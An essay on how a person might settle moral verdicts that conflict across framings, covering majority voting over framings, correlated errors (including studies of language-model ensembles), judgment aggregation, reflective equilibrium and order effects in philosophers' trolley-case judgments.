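*Fallible but improvable* concludes that people can improve their moral judgments when they can reconsider them, and that we shouldn't dismiss those judgments as unreliable just because the first answers are flawed. The inconsistency score supports this only if improving means becoming more consistent, because it measures the gap between two ratings and not where they end up. Someone who first rates two equivalent cases 2 and 5 can then rate both 2, both 3 or both 5, and her score for that pair falls to zero whichever she chooses.

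Suppose 100 people each judge an act wrong in one version of a case and not wrong in an equivalent version. Each person has one correct verdict and one mistaken one, so 100 of their 200 verdicts are correct. After comparing the versions, they all become consistent. If 60 of them settle on the correct verdict, 120 verdicts are now correct. If only 40 do, the number falls to 80, and the other 60 people, who were each right about one version, are now wrong about both. If 50 do, the number of mistakes stays the same even though everyone is now consistent.

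To find out which of these happens, researchers would have to record which rating each person changed, and include some pairs where they had independent reasons to consider one verdict correct. Bohnet and her colleagues had such reasons in the hiring study, because they could check whether employers chose the candidate who performed better.

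## Should the verdict reached under most framings win?

A person could describe a case in many ways, note her verdict each time, and keep the verdict she reaches most often. She would need at least three framings, because with only two, conflicting verdicts would tie.

### Framings as jurors

The main argument for going with the majority comes from a theorem about juries that Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, Condorcet assumed that jurors vote independently and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these assumptions, a larger jury's majority is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. To apply the theorem to framings, we treat each framing as a juror and the person's verdict under it as a vote.

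If there are *n* framings, *n* is odd, and each has a probability *p* of producing the right verdict, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking *k* framings out of *n*. With 11 framings, this adds up the chances of getting exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11 correct verdicts.

| Number of framings | Majority right if each framing is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each framing is right 40% of the time |
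|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The figure of 75% is an average over every way the 11 votes could split. Once the person has her verdicts, the margin matters more than this average. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where *p* is the chance that each framing is right and *d* is the difference between the two sides' vote counts. If each framing is right 60% of the time, a unanimous verdict from 11 framings is right 99% of the time and an 8–3 verdict 88% of the time. A 6–5 verdict is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single framing.

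If each framing is more likely to mislead than to help, adding framings makes the majority verdict less likely to be right. In the right-hand column of the table, which shows this situation, an 8–3 verdict is right only 12% of the time. The person can't tell from the split whether she is in this situation, and she could be in it even if most of her moral judgments are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can be right about most questions and still be wrong about most questions of a confusing kind. Cases where framings conflict may well be of that kind.

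The theorem also assumes that one verdict is correct regardless of how the vote turns out. A standard that a society had already settled on could make it correct, so the assumption doesn't require moral facts independent of human beings.

### What shared bias does to the vote

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government asking economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The government prevents them from talking to one another, but they all see the same evidence, which makes the banks look healthier than they are, and many rely on the same theories. If one economist is wrong, the others probably are too, even though none of them influenced another.

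One person's verdicts under 11 framings have much in common, since they all come from the same upbringing and moral outlook. Suppose there is a 70% chance that her outlook is sound on questions of this kind. If it is sound, each framing leads her to the right verdict 75% of the time, and if it is unsound, only 25% of the time. A single framing is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 11 is right only 69% of the time, and no number of framings can raise that above 70%, because adding framings doesn't correct an unsound outlook.

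In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of a majority verdict among language models. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, is contradicted by it or neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In the main test of 1,000 items, the models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If models with the same individual error rates had erred independently, their majority verdict would have been right about 94% of the time.

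Kohli converts the overlap in errors into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters would almost never be wrong together. Giving more weight to the better models barely helped. Standard methods of weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

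If 11 framings had the same correlation, they would also be worth about 2.2 votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a rough formula for turning effective votes into accuracy:

P ≈ Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/N))

where *N* is the number of effective votes and Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a value. With *p* at 60%, the formula gives 75% for 11 independent framings and about 62% for 2.2 effective ones. Nearly all of the gain over a single framing has gone. The correlation for moral framings could be quite different from the one for language models, so this shows only how sensitive the result is.

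Some pairs of framings always produce opposite verdicts. If the word "killing" always makes a person condemn turning the trolley and the word "saving" always makes her accept it, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. The two verdicts cancel out in a majority count, so the other framings decide the outcome.

Framings may also differ in reliability. Suppose one leads to the right verdict 80% of the time, two others do so 60% of the time, and all three are independent. The majority verdict is then right only 74% of the time, so the person would do better to use the best framing alone. But she would need to know which framing was best, and she turned to the vote because she didn't know.

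### Who chooses and counts the framings

A case can be described in any number of ways, so the majority verdict can depend on which descriptions we count. Suppose someone calls turning the trolley wrong when she reads that it will "kill a man", but not wrong when she reads that it will "save five people" or "send the trolley onto the side track". "Not wrong" wins two to one. If we add "take a man's life" and "end a man's life", and she responds to them as she did to "kill a man", "wrong" wins three to two, even though she has learned nothing new about the act.

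Paraphrases also make a vote look better informed than it is. Suppose that each of 11 framings gives the right verdict 60% of the time, and that five of them are paraphrases that always produce the same verdict, while the other six are independent. The majority is then right 62% of the time, compared with 75% if all 11 were independent. If six of the 11 are paraphrases of one another, their shared verdict always wins, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

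Someone counting verdicts could give each group of paraphrases a single vote, but would then have to decide which descriptions belong together. "Kill a man" and "let the trolley hit a man" might be two wordings of one description, or they might differ in a way that matters morally. Weighting each framing by how often people use it would avoid this question, but would give the most votes to whichever description newspapers or campaigners happened to prefer.

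#### Everyday dilemmas in different versions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) shows how much the choice of versions can matter. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then chose among five verdicts: the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or more information was needed. The researchers compared each of the 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts with the same model's most common verdict over three readings of the original.

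| Type of change | Versions per post | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 3 | Adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Point of view | 2 | Telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Persuasion | 6 | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |

The surface changes had little or no effect beyond ordinary fluctuation, since a model's verdict varied across three runs of the original in 8.3% of cases. The point-of-view changes clearly had more effect. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the surface changes but flipped when the point of view changed.

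In a vote on one of those dilemmas, the original and the three surface versions would produce one verdict and at most two point-of-view versions would produce another, so the original verdict would win by at least four votes to two. If the researchers had written one surface version and five point-of-view versions, it could have lost by five votes to two. The number of versions of each type depends on how the researchers designed the experiment, not on who was at fault.

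It is also unclear which versions should count toward the majority. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a change in point of view can affect how intentional an act seems or how close the people seem, which may matter morally. The point-of-view versions also came with different answer labels, which could explain some of the changes in verdict. Some of the persuasion versions add new facts, such as the narrator admitting that this isn't the first time. Changing the verdict after such an admission may be a reasonable response to evidence, so that version shouldn't count as another framing of the same case.

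Verdicts also depend on the format of the question. On 100 of the original posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to a separate message changed 22.5%. Combining these formats with the 12 versions of each post would multiply the number of possible votes. These models are well behind today's strongest, but extended reasoning only raised the share of cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under three formats from 67.8% to 69.2%.

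### Voting on linked claims

A person's moral judgments often depend on one another, so adopting the majority verdict across framings for each judgment separately can create a new inconsistency. Suppose she thinks that turning the trolley is wrong if and only if two claims are true: turning it would be killing the man, and it is wrong to kill one person to save five. She considers the case under three framings.

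| Framing | Turning the trolley would be killing the man | It is wrong to kill one to save five | Turning the trolley is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Killing one" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Saving five" | Yes | No | No |
| "Redirecting a danger" | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Her judgments are consistent under each framing. But the majority accepts both claims and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

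Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a valid contract, and a different majority that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Applied to framings, their theorem says that no method of combining judgments can always give a complete and consistent set, including everything that follows from it, while also meeting three conditions:

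- It accepts any combination of judgments, as long as those under each framing are consistent.
- It treats all framings alike.
- It treats all claims alike, so that each result depends only on the votes for that claim.

List and Pettit describe several ways to resolve the conflict, each of which gives something up. The person could vote only on the two supporting claims and accept what follows, which is that turning the trolley is wrong. She could instead vote only on the conclusion, and the result would be that turning the trolley is not wrong. She can't choose between these methods by counting the votes. She could also take all her verdicts from one framing, but then she needs a reason for choosing it, as she would with a canonical framing.

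Another option is to require more than a simple majority. For *k* linked claims, a threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes rules out contradictions. With three claims and 11 framings, she would need at least eight votes to accept or reject a claim. In the table, she would need all three votes, but no claim gets a unanimous answer, so the method leaves her without a verdict, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does when framings disagree.

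Majority voting is safe if an odd number of framings can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, those that support it are all on one side and those that oppose it are all on the other. The majority's judgments are then consistent because they match those of the middle framing. Such an arrangement could exist if the framings differed only in how vividly they described the man's death. The framings in the table can't be arranged this way because they draw attention to different issues.

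### Relying on people the framing does not affect

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) count people rather than framings, and rely on those who would choose the same option however a question was framed. This is similar to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but it doesn't require seeing the same person's choices under more than one framing.

Their example is an internet company that wants to use customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40% consent. If they have to opt out, 65% do. The difference is a framing effect because customers have the same two options either way. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

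1. What a customer really prefers doesn't depend on the framing.
2. The customers who see each framing are alike, for example because the company assigned them at random.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both framings prefers what she chooses.
4. The framing pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody consents only when the default is to refuse.

The fourth assumption implies that the 40% who opt in would also consent if consent were the default, and that the 35% who opt out would also refuse if refusal were the default. Only the remaining 25% follow the default.

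| Group | Choice under opt-in | Choice under opt-out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always consent | Consent | Consent | 40% |
| Never consent | Refuse | Refuse | 35% |
| Follow the default | Refuse | Consent | 25% |

The unaffected customers make up 75% of all customers, and 40/75 of them, about 53%, prefer to consent. Demaree-Cotton uses the same arithmetic to estimate how many verdicts depend on framing, but Goldin and Reck use it to find out what the unaffected people prefer.

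The same calculation works for the trolley experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello. If the order of cases pushed everyone it affected in the same direction, 78% of people would accept turning the trolley in either order and 6% would reject it in either order. So about 93% of the people unaffected by order (78/84) would accept turning it. Someone whose verdict changed with the order could treat this as advice from people with steadier views.

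#### Whether the unaffected speak for everyone

We can't tell from the privacy data what the 25% who follow the default prefer. If they all want to refuse, 40% of all customers prefer to consent, and if they all want to consent, 65% do. The overall figure would be 53% only if their preferences split in the same proportions as those of the customers unaffected by the default. Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail in many cases. For example, people with weak preferences have less reason to make the effort to reject a default, and most of them may prefer the same option. In a study of enrolment in a company pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were sensitive to the default were more likely to want to enrol than those who weren't.

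One remedy is to compare affected and unaffected people who are alike in other ways, such as education. Another is to vary how susceptible people are to a framing without changing what they want. In a moral experiment, researchers might give some people more time to think and see which verdicts are more common among those whose answers stop depending on the framing as a result. They would have to assume that extra time affects verdicts only by making people less sensitive to the framing.

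The results also change if some people go against the trend. In the privacy example, the 53% then becomes a minimum, and the true share of unaffected customers who prefer to consent could be as high as 100%. More surprisingly, Goldin and Reck show that most people can prefer an option that most people reject under every framing. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Share | Chooses the option under A | Chooses the option under B | Prefers the option |
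|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose it | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never choose it | 30% | No | No | No |
| Choose it only under A | 30% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choose it only under B | 30% | No | Yes | Yes |

Only 40% of people choose the option under each framing, but 70% prefer it. Someone who went by the more popular option under each framing would get the same answer both times and draw the wrong conclusion about what most people want.

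#### When a bias operates under every framing

The third assumption, that steady choices are the right ones, fails if every framing contains the same bias. Goldin and Reck describe people choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, with one of the two set as the default. Some people take the money now whatever the default is, because they give too much weight to the present. Their choices are steady but bad by their own long-term standards. Researchers can't detect this by changing only the default, but they could by also offering the same choice with both payments delayed, which removes the temptation of immediate money.

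The assumption is riskier still for moral verdicts. It is fairly plausible that someone who always keeps her data private wants it to be private, but a moral verdict can stay the same across framings because of a prejudice. If people care less about a starving child because she lives abroad, they will probably do so whether the question is about saving her or letting her die. The people unaffected by the framing would then agree with one another, and Goldin and Reck's method would yield their shared mistake as the best estimate.

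### Answers that stay stable under paraphrase

A method for training language models also treats stability as a sign of correctness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, start from a weakness of majority voting. If a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, sampling more answers makes the wrong one more certain to win. They therefore have the model paraphrase each question and answer both versions several times. If an answer's share is *p*₀ for the original and *p*₁ for the paraphrase, its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

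score = 2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either share is low. Suppose a model gives three different answers to a maths problem.

| Answer | Share for the original | Share for the paraphrase | Sum of shares | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35% | 35% | 70% | 35% |
| 15 | 65% | 10% | 75% | 17% |
| 18 | 0% | 55% | 55% | 0% |

Adding up the shares gives 15, while the harmonic mean gives 12, the only answer common under both wordings. Using the harmonic mean assumes that the right answer is about equally common under equivalent wordings, while wrong answers vary in frequency from one wording to another. The method then trains the model towards the selected answer.

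Wang and colleagues tested their method on four sets of maths problems (MATH500, GSM8K, AIME 2024 and AMC), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broad test of academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). They used five open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Their method beat the others that don't need correct answers in 28 of the 30 model-test combinations. Much of the improvement came from parts of the method other than the harmonic mean. When they replaced only the harmonic mean with majority voting, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 78.5% to 77.3% for one model and from 79.8% to 79.0% for another.

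None of the tests covered moral dilemmas, where the central assumption is harder to defend. A wrong answer to a maths problem often comes from a slip that rewording the problem can prevent, but a moral bias may persist through any number of paraphrases. Self-Harmony would then select the biased verdict because it is stable.

The harmonic mean also can't help with a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong", because with only two answers it always gives the same winner as adding up the shares. Suppose a model calls turning the trolley wrong in 90% of its answers to a "killing" description and 20% of its answers to a "saving" description. The shares for "wrong" add up to 110%, against 90% for "not wrong", and the harmonic mean is also higher for "wrong", at 33% against 18%. If the model always says "wrong" under the first description and "not wrong" under the second, both verdicts have a harmonic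 mean of zero.

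## Should general principles settle the conflict?

A person could look for a general principle that she has good reason to accept, instead of counting verdicts, and give up whichever verdict the principle contradicts. If people should always save as many lives as possible, turning the trolley is not wrong, and she should give up the verdict she reached when the description mentioned killing. If nobody may ever kill an innocent person, she should give up the other verdict.

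A principle can do this because it refers to features of the act, such as how many people die, that stay the same when the description changes. But these two principles support opposite verdicts, so she needs a reason to trust one principle over the other that doesn't depend on the disputed verdicts. Wording can also affect how she applies a principle, since the "saving" description may make turning the trolley seem less like killing.

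### Why some principles may be more reliable than verdicts on cases

In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) argues that some general moral intuitions deserve more trust than intuitions about particular cases. He defines an intuition as how something seems to a person before she reasons about it. Particular cases stir stronger emotions than abstract principles do. Evolution is more likely to have shaped our reactions to specific behaviour, such as incest, than our views on abstract principles, which our distant ancestors probably never considered. Cultures also teach specific rules, such as who may marry whom, but rarely take a clear position on abstract questions.

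Abstract principles have a different weakness in that people judge them by the typical cases that come to mind. Huemer's example is the claim that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. It sounds right until we imagine two assassins firing at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but the other would have killed him anyway. Rules of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong", have both weaknesses.

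This gives a person some reason to give up the "killing" verdict on the trolley. She might defend that verdict by saying that avoiding harm matters more than helping, which is a rule of the middling kind. She could defend the "saving" verdict with the abstract principle that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. But that principle also seems to imply that pushing the man off the footbridge is right, so the footbridge case may be a counterexample to it, just as the assassins case is to the claim about causes. She can't tell whether it is a counterexample until she decides how much to trust a verdict on a particular case.

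Huemer considers one kind of abstract intuition unusually trustworthy. He calls these intuitions formal, because they limit what an ethical theory can look like without calling anything good or bad. They include:

- If one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third.
- If two things are exactly alike in every non-evaluative respect, they are morally alike.
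- Choosing A and B together over A and C together has the same moral status as choosing B over C when A is already there.

The second of these helps to create framing conflicts by requiring one verdict for one act, but it doesn't favour either verdict. The third bears on whether an official facing the disease problem should count deaths from all causes. Including the two million people who will die of other causes whatever she does may make the two programmes feel almost equal. It shouldn't change her verdict, though the principle doesn't settle which programme she should choose.

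The first principle can settle a conflict only when the verdicts under one framing are inconsistent with one another. Suppose that under the "die" wording the official preferred the gamble to the certain programme, the certain programme to a third one, and the third one to the gamble. She would then have a reason to distrust that wording. In the earlier example with three programmes, she ranked the programmes A, B, C under "saved" and B, A, C under "die", and neither ranking is circular.

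The philosopher W. D. Ross relied on another kind of general principle, which states only what counts for or against an act. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested whether framing affects judgments of this kind. In two experiments, with 199 and 204 participants, he found no sign that the judgments depended on whether the person acting was "you" or "Abigail". But in the first, about a quarter of participants didn't agree that causing a bystander's death counted against an act. In the second, 20% were inconsistent about whether saving five people counted in favour of an act, answering one way for diverting the trolley and another for pushing someone in front of it.

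Ross's principles wouldn't settle the conflict even if everyone accepted them. A person can agree that the man's death counts against turning the trolley and that saving five people counts in favour, and still reach either verdict. Ross denied that we can ever know what we ought to do, all things considered.

### Fitting principles to cases

The philosophers Frances Kamm and Jeff McMahan work in the opposite direction, treating a strong verdict on a case as evidence that a principle must fit. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene (2011) cite Kamm as one philosopher who openly tries to systematise moral intuitions.

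In the trolley cases, "save as many lives as possible" conflicts with the verdict that pushing the man is wrong, and "never kill" conflicts with the verdict that turning the trolley is permissible. The doctrine of double effect fits both verdicts, because the man's death is the means of saving the five only when someone pushes him. Philosophers then test the doctrine on new cases. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five people, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the man. Hitting him is now the means of saving them, so the doctrine seems to forbid turning the trolley. If turning it still seems permissible, the doctrine needs changing.

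Testing principles on cases can expose the overgeneralisation that Huemer worries about. But it can't directly resolve a framing conflict, because no principle fits two opposed verdicts on the same act. Someone who holds both verdicts has to leave out at least one of them before she starts testing.

The verdicts also have to be steady enough to serve as evidence. Andow describes research by Matthew Liao and colleagues in which more people accepted acting in the loop case after reading the switch case than after reading a pushing case. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's (2012) blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, the philosopher Michael Otsuka wondered whether most moral philosophers accept turning the trolley in loop cases only because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the loop case alongside the ordinary trolley case. When he showed students the footbridge case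 and then a version of the loop case, most of those who gave an opinion said killing the man was impermissible in both.

If Otsuka's conjecture is right, philosophers have been testing the doctrine against a verdict that depends on the order in which they encountered the cases. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem. They found no strong relationship between the order of the cases in a paper and its author's conclusions.

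### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed that a person adjust her principles and her verdicts on cases to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes a mismatch as the start of a back and forth in which either the principles or the verdicts can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) notes that people can reject a moral theory because its implications for particular cases seem wrong on reflection. The starting judgments can also be general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality".

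In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles only to her own moral judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed in 1979, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those about what a person is or what morality does for a society.

Someone who condemns turning the trolley can reach a narrow reflective equilibrium by adopting the principle "never kill". To reach a wide one, she also has to consider Harsanyi's veil-of-ignorance argument for maximising overall benefit, which supports turning the trolley. She might then change her verdict, or she might decide that the argument leaves out people's right not to be killed. Unlike moral consistency reasoning, which compares one case with another, wide reflective equilibrium brings in theoretical arguments, but it still doesn't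 determine which verdict to give up.

### Scoring a position

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. A person's position consists of her commitments, *C*, which are the claims she accepts, and a theory, *T*, which is a consistent set of principles. The model scores the position on three measures:

- Account is how well the theory fits the commitments. It falls when a commitment contradicts the theory or doesn't follow from it, and when the theory implies something the person hasn't accepted.
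- Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- Faithfulness is how well she has kept to her starting commitments, *C*₀. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total score is

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

where the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The computer finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

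In one example, the person starts with four commitments, two of which contradict each other. Three of the four follow from a single principle, so the model keeps those and drops the fourth. This is like giving up the least entrenched belief, except that the ranking comes from how well each belief fits with the others. In another example, the starting commitments are evenly divided between two incompatible principles. Two final positions tie for the best score, and the model picks one at random. Someone whose conflicting verdicts fit her other beliefs equally well would face the same tie.

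The weights can also decide which verdict she drops. Here is an invented example with a simpler scoring rule than the one in the model. Suppose that a person starts with four verdicts:

1. Turning the trolley is wrong (from the "killing" description).
2. Turning the trolley is not wrong (from the "saving" description).
3. Pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong.
4. A lifeboat crew that can reach either five swimmers or one should go to the five.

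She considers two theories. The first has one principle, "always save as many lives as possible", and would require her to give up verdicts 1 and 3. The second has two principles, "never kill an innocent person" and "otherwise, save as many lives as possible", and would require her to give up only verdict 2. Here, systematicity is 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness is the share of her starting verdicts that she keeps. She keeps only verdicts that her theory implies, so account is 1 for both theories.

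| | Save the most lives | Never kill, otherwise save the most lives |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Faithfulness | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Score with weights 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Score with weights 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Trolley verdict she gives up | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" |

Swapping the weights on systematicity and faithfulness changes which trolley verdict she gives up. The second theory scores higher whenever faithfulness has more than twice the weight of systematicity.

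Which theory wins also depends on which cases she has considered. Suppose she had also started with the verdict that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. The second theory would then keep four of her five verdicts and the first only two, so the second would win if faithfulness had more than 1.25 times the weight of systematicity.

Beisbart and colleagues found that a range of weights around theirs gives the same results in their own examples, apart from the tie. But two people can both follow the method correctly and give up different verdicts if one cares more about simplicity and the other cares more about her original convictions. Such differences may be common. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built another model in which every member of a community reaches an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard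 to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

### How the order of cases affects philosophers

Reflective equilibrium starts from a person's existing judgments, so it matters whether training in philosophy makes those judgments steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. Cushman and Greene put the number of philosophers at about 280, all with a master's degree or doctorate in the subject. Participants rated pairs of cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, and the researchers varied which case came first. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the share who rated a switch case and a pushing case the same:

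| Group | Switch case first | Pushing case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| All philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and expertise in ethics | 50% | 75% |

As in the experiments on lay people, order mainly affects the switch case, which people rate more harshly when they have just condemned pushing.

At the end, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect of saving them. They counted the answer "worse" as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Of the philosophers who had read the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read the pushing case first.

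The gap was wider when the researchers also considered the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck (for example, whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree). When both orders encouraged people to treat the cases in each pair differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed double effect. When both orders encouraged people to treat them alike, 28% did. Among the ethics specialists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

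Philosophers' support for a principle that distinguishes between lucky and unlucky wrongdoers also shifted. Their support for the principle that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions did not shift, although Schwitzgebel said that order effects in opposite directions made that part of the experiment hard to interpret. Non-philosophers' support shifted only for the principle about actions and omissions.

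#### A larger experiment with time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy (94% had PhDs) and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each read a switch case and either a pushing case or a "drop" case, in which a lever drops the victim in front of the boxcar. The researchers asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

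Across all participants, 24% rated pushing and switching the same when the switch case came first, and 45% when it came second. For dropping and switching, the figures were 46% and 70%. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took and made them less likely to rate the two cases the same, but did not detectably reduce the effect of order.

Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order either. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The larger gap among specialists could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem, had expertise in it or held a stable opinion about it were no less affected by the order than the rest.

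Participants also answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first version they saw used "die" and 32% when it used "saved". The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%.

The effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not reappear. The doctrine was endorsed by 59% of philosophers who read the switch case first and 62% of those who read it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new experiment differed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original. Order also had no detectable effect on answers about whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming him less personally. But those answers did depend on which case philosophers had read, with 32% calling face-to-face harm better after the drop case and 22% after the pushing case.

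Together, the two experiments are good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later studies have confirmed this. The evidence that order affects their principles is much weaker.

#### Objections to the experiments

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood suggest that people may learn something from the first case that reasonably changes their view of the second. They also note that perceptual judgments show order effects, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our senses. Schwitzgebel (2015) replies that experts are unlikely to learn much about such familiar cases in a few minutes, and that how much order effects should worry us depends on their size and frequency. Participants answered the question about double effect after reading all the cases, so learning from one case before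 seeing the next can't easily explain the 2012 result.

Regina Rini finds it odd that philosophers didn't just repeat the answers they had always given. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but ignore global poverty, he would remember his answer rather than work it out again. She suspects that the philosophers who showed order effects had no settled view, and that this would do little harm as long as they didn't rely on those intuitions in their work. The 2015 result for people who reported stable opinions counts against her suspicion, but Rini doubts that such reports are accurate, since few professionals like to call their opinions unstable. The results are also compatible with most philosophers being unaffected by order.

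### Whether a principle can have independent support

We can't use a principle to decide between two verdicts if we accepted the principle because of one of them. Suppose a philosopher reads the switch case first, accepts turning the trolley, rejects pushing the man and adopts the doctrine of double effect to explain the difference. If another description later leads her to condemn turning the trolley, the doctrine will support her original verdict. A colleague who read the footbridge case first might condemn both acts and conclude that killing is always wrong, and his principle will support the opposite verdict. The order in which they read the cases led each of them to both a verdict and the principle that supports it.

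To avoid this, she can set aside both verdicts on turning the trolley and ask whether unrelated cases still support her principle. If the principle is double effect, those cases might include a doctor who gives a dying patient painkillers that will shorten the patient's life, or a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that civilians nearby will die.

Huemer explains how agreement among judgments can be good evidence even if most of them are mistaken. A detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence plate, and the other four each report a different one. The two who agree are probably right, because people who misremember a plate are very unlikely to give the same number. He thinks correct moral intuitions should similarly fit together better than mistaken ones.

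The analogy is less convincing for verdicts of "wrong" and "not wrong", because any two people who are mistaken about the same yes-or-no question agree with each other. A person's verdicts on different cases may also share a cause. Cushman and Greene argue that harmful actions seem worse than harmful omissions partly because people more readily see someone as causing and intending a result when that person acts, even if the act is only rolling a ball at bowling pins. That tendency could affect verdicts about medicine, war and trolleys, so agreement among them would not rule out a shared mistake.

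The experiments give two further reasons for caution. In 2012, the order in which people read the moral luck cases seemed to affect their support for double effect, although those cases have nothing to do with means and side effects. In 2015, 60% of non-philosophers endorsed double effect after reading the pushing case, compared with 50% after the drop case. The victim's death is a means in both cases, so the physical push seems to have increased support for the principle, even though the principle isn't about pushing.

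Cases that differ more from the trolley case are less likely to share its framing problem, but they are also less useful for choosing between principles. For instance, "never kill" and double effect both condemn a surgeon who takes a patient's organs. To choose between these principles, the person judging needs a case in which someone dies as a side effect, such as the bombing of a factory. But her verdict on that case could depend on whether the description mentions "killing civilians" or "destroying a weapons factory".

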